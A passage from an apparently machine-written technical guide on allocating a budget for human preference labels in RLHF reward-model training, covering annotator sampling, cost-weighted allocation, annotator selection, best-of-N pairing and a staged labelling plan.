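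A second label from the same person helps show whether people disagree because they want different things. The wording of the task can also cause disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, annotated the same RLHF data several times under different conditions to separate disagreement caused by the items, the annotators and the form of the task.

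Collecting more labels per item makes sense when the developer wants to predict the disagreement among annotators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that more responses per item are an efficient way to reach statistical significance when the evaluation metric depends on the whole distribution of responses. But each further label on the same item helps less. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will vote. On one dataset, the first additional vote on an item lowered the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. At all 15 budget settings, spreading the budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

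The same arithmetic applies to annotators. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a reward model's loss on its training labels and its loss across the whole population. The variance in the bound has the form (kτ² + v)/n, where k is now the number of labels per annotator and τ² measures how much annotators differ. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one label from each annotator. With few annotators, part of the gap remains no matter how many labels each one gives.

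Suppose the rate at which people prefer sourced answers has a standard deviation of 0.2 between people. With 10,000 labels from 20 people, the estimate of the population's average rate has a standard error of 0.045, almost all of it due to which people were chosen. With ten labels from each of 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.008. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, which makes training and supervision easier but leaves a large error from the choice of people if the data are meant to represent a wider public.

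One label per person is too few to learn much about that person. Barreto and colleagues propose a reward model with shared features and separate weights for each user, and fitting those weights takes several labels from the same user. Developers therefore need to record anonymous annotator IDs, however they split the budget.

### Unequal noise and unequal cost

Labels on some questions cost more or are noisier than others. Suppose the developer wants a weighted average over several groups of questions. Group i has weight wᵢ, a label variance of vᵢ and a price of cᵢ per label. The variance of the average is the sum of wᵢ²vᵢ/nᵢ. Minimising this for a fixed total cost gives

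nᵢ proportional to wᵢ·√(vᵢ/cᵢ).

If one group's labels cost four times as much as another's, it should get half as many labels, all else being equal. In survey statistics, the version of this rule in which every label costs the same is called Neyman allocation.

Suppose 40% of an assistant's questions are medical and need expert annotators at $4 per label, with a label variance of 0.16. A crowd can judge the other 60% at $0.25 per label, with a variance of 0.25. The rule gives 0.4 × √(0.16/4) = 0.08 for experts and 0.6 × √(0.25/0.25) = 0.6 for the crowd, or 2 expert labels for every 15 crowd labels. The table compares ways to spend $11,750.

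| Split | Expert labels | Crowd labels | Budget needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 2,000 | 15,000 | 1.00 |
| Equal spending | 1,469 | 23,500 | 1.13 |
| In proportion to the questions | 2,686 | 4,029 | 1.70 |
| Equal numbers of labels | 2,765 | 2,765 | 2.22 |

The rule assumes that the variances are known, but rough estimates from a pilot are enough, because precision changes slowly near the best split.

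It doesn't apply when experts and the crowd answer the same questions and the crowd is systematically wrong. If crowd labels overstate a share by 0.05, collecting more of them doesn't remove that error. With that error and the prices and variances above, crowd labels alone give a more accurate estimate than expert labels alone for budgets up to about $230, and a less accurate one beyond that. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) finds a similar pattern in experiments with language models, where high-quality labels cost $1 and weak ones $0.10. Weak labels alone worked best for small budgets, a mixture for medium ones and high-quality labels alone for large ones. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical method for evaluating models that combines both sources, with less bias than crowd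 labels alone and less variance than expert labels alone.

### Which annotator to ask

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. Each annotator has a separate consistency parameter β for each type of question, so a label provides

β²p(1 − p)·xxᵀ

units of Fisher information, where x is the feature difference and p = σ(βΔ) for a reward difference of Δ. At each step, the algorithm selects the combination of pair and annotator that most increases the determinant of the total information, which is the D-optimal criterion.

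They prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. The table gives β²p(1 − p) for three annotators.

| Reward difference Δ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

When one answer is much better than the other, a consistent annotator will almost certainly choose it, so the choice gives little information about the size of the gap. A less consistent annotator sometimes picks the worse answer, and how often this happens shows how large the gap is. Consistent annotators are therefore most useful on pairs of similar quality. They are also the best choice for any pair if the developer only needs to know which answer is better.

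Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that non-lawyers should also judge legal answers. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it assumes that all annotators share one reward function and differ only in random error. If people without legal training consistently favour confident but wrong answers, their labels would bias the reward model.

In a simulation with 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only annotators, 1.48 when it chose only pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing pairs therefore reduced the error more than choosing annotators. The team also tested the method on PRISM, with annotators in 14 groups and questions in 22 topics. After 5,000 labels, each reward model picked the best of two to four answers. With a batch size of 50, the selected answers had an average human rating of 69.7 when the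 algorithm chose both annotators and pairs, and 68.7 with random selection. With a batch size of 100, the ratings were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only pairs gave 68.4 at both batch sizes, slightly worse than random selection.

The 5,000 labels don't include those needed to estimate how consistent each person is. Liu and colleagues estimate this consistency, β, from existing preference data before selection starts. Estimating β with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 60 labels for an annotator with β = 1 who judges pairs with a known reward difference of 2. Doing this for each combination of 14 groups and 22 topics would take about 18,000 labels, several times the budget for learning the reward. The simulations suggest that the method tolerates moderate errors in β, so a new project could start with one value per annotator, as earlier work on selecting annotators did. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers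 On A Budget* (2024) estimates each annotator's accuracy from a small set of images with known labels. A project collecting comparisons could similarly use pairs in which one answer has an obvious factual error, although accuracy on such pairs may not carry over to matters of taste.

### Forming pairs from N sampled answers

Developers often sample N answers to a prompt, have a person or model pick the best one, and pair it with a worse one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses four ways to choose the worse answer, assuming that the person or model always picks the best answer correctly.

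| Rejected answer | Ranking learned from unlimited data |
|---|---|
| A new random answer, sampled separately | The true ranking |
| The worst of a separate set of N answers | The true ranking |
| A random one of the other N − 1 answers | Approaches the true ranking as N grows |
| The worst of the same N answers | Approaches the true ranking as N grows, more quickly |

A separately sampled answer is sometimes better than the chosen one. For a random answer, the probability is 1/(N + 1), or 20% for N = 4. The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly because of these reversals. When both answers come from the same set, the chosen one is always better, so training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging every reward difference. The result then depends on how the reward model is constrained.

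When the rejected answer is a new random one and there are many possible answers, the learned reward is (N − 1)·log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the policy's answers that are no better than the answer being scored. An answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 higher than one at the 50th for N = 2, and 8.8 higher for N = 16. These margins depend on N and on which answers the policy tends to give, not on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Developers who change N should therefore rescale the scores before reusing an old KL penalty.

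A larger N widens every margin, which makes the order of two answers easier to learn. It also lowers connectivity, because almost every comparison includes one of the very best answers. When the rejected answer is a new random one, both answers come from the worse half of the policy's answers in 1 of 8 pairs for N = 2, but in 1 of 131,000 for N = 16. When the rejected answer is the worst of N, nearly all comparisons are between the very best and the very worst answers as N grows, and few include answers from the middle of the range.

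In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues found that a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 points higher than that of N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model supplying the labels, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. In this setting, a small N matched the accuracy of a larger N as the data grew but did not exceed it.

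They conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but each pair can take many labels to build. They count about log₂N comparisons to find the best of N answers in a tournament, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Building the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would thus take 30,720 human comparisons, almost four times as many as labelling 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many options at a glance, as they may with images, or if a model does most of the selection.

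The policy that produces the answers also matters, because the margin between two answers grows when the policy produces more answers of intermediate quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many mediocre answers to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. In a test on SafeRLHF with N = 4, accuracy rose when they sampled more answers from around the 15th percentile of quality and fell when they sampled more from around the 85th. On mathematics problems, sampling more of the best answers also reduced accuracy.

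Sampling answers from the current policy has a different advantage, since the reward model will have to score such answers. Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that labelling them during training is more efficient. Mixing answers from the current policy with some from a weaker one seems reasonable, but these results don't show what the proportions should be.

### More labels or a larger reward model

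According to the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted, doubling a model's parameters adds roughly half a point of accuracy, about the same as increasing the number of labels by 38%. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for a human preference label and calculates a price of $0.0011 for a label from GPT-4o. The table gives the cost of 38% more labels at these prices.

| Labels already collected | Extra labels | Cost with people | Cost with GPT-4o |
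|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3,100 | $2,000 | $3 |
| 80,000 | 31,000 | $20,000 | $34 |
| 800,000 | 306,000 | $205,000 | $340 |

With 80,000 human labels, doubling the size of the reward model is a better use of money than buying more labels if it costs less than about $20,000. That cost has to include scoring every answer during policy training, because a larger model costs more each time it runs, while a label is paid for only once. As the dataset grows, the same gain takes more labels, so enlarging the model becomes more attractive.

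Time can matter more than money. In the annotation project for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labelling each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 31,000 labels would take 10 to 15 weeks.

These figures are only a starting point, because they are extrapolated from one dataset collected in 2022. In the larger experiments by Wang and colleagues, more data did not improve a small model's performance on questions with objective answers, so a developer in that situation would have to enlarge the model first. Cheap labels can also add very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its seed data produced almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs kept helping. Before buying many more labels, a developer can check the effective sample size described earlier by fitting the current model to half of the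 existing labels and then to all of them.

### A staged plan when both unknowns remain

A developer who knows neither the reward nor how people produce their answers has to use the first labels to learn something about both. The table gives an example of how to divide a budget of 20,000 labels.

| Use | Labels | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out random pairs, one label each | 2,000 | One label per pair is proved best for comparing two models, with the exceptions above |
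| Pilot on random pairs, one label each | 2,200 | Convergence is proved for linear rewards and Bradley-Terry choices |
| Second label from another person on 500 pilot pairs | 500 | Reasonable |
| Second label from the same person on 300 pilot pairs | 300 | Reasonable |
| Adaptively chosen pairs, in batches | 12,000 | Savings proved under Bradley-Terry and tested mostly with simulated annotators |
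| Random pairs mixed into those batches | 3,000 | Reasonable |

No theorem gives these exact numbers. With 500 and 300 repeats, the two disagreement rates have standard errors of about 2 percentage points, which makes them precise enough to choose between quite different plans. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, one reward function with noisy labels may be adequate. If they contradict each other much more often, the developer should recruit more annotators and consider separate rewards for different groups. If both rates are close to 50%, people probably can't judge these pairs, and changing the task is better than buying more labels.

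The pilot is too small to estimate thousands of weights, so the first adaptive batches should contain comparisons with varied feature differences, which a developer can calculate without labels. The developer can then use the estimated rewards to choose later batches, selecting for broad coverage if the goal is an accurate reward function, or for large plausible reward gaps if the goal is to fine-tune a policy directly. At 2,500 labels a week, this stage takes six weeks, so weekly batches would leave time to refit the model between them.

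The random pairs in each batch protect against a wrong model of how people choose. They also let the developer test adaptive querying directly, by training one reward model on the 3,000 random labels and another on 3,000 adaptive ones, then comparing the two on the held-out set. That set should contain current prompts and answers. If the model is meant to serve a wider public, the set should also contain labels from people who did not label the training data.

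If the two models disagree on 20% of the 2,000 held-out pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point. If accuracy rises by 1 to 2 points with each doubling of the data, a tenfold saving in labels would produce a gap of 3 to 7 points, which the test would probably detect. A twofold saving would produce a gap of only 1 to 2 points, which could easily go unnoticed. It therefore seems reasonable to switch from adaptive batches to random pairs only if the adaptive batches do clearly worse.
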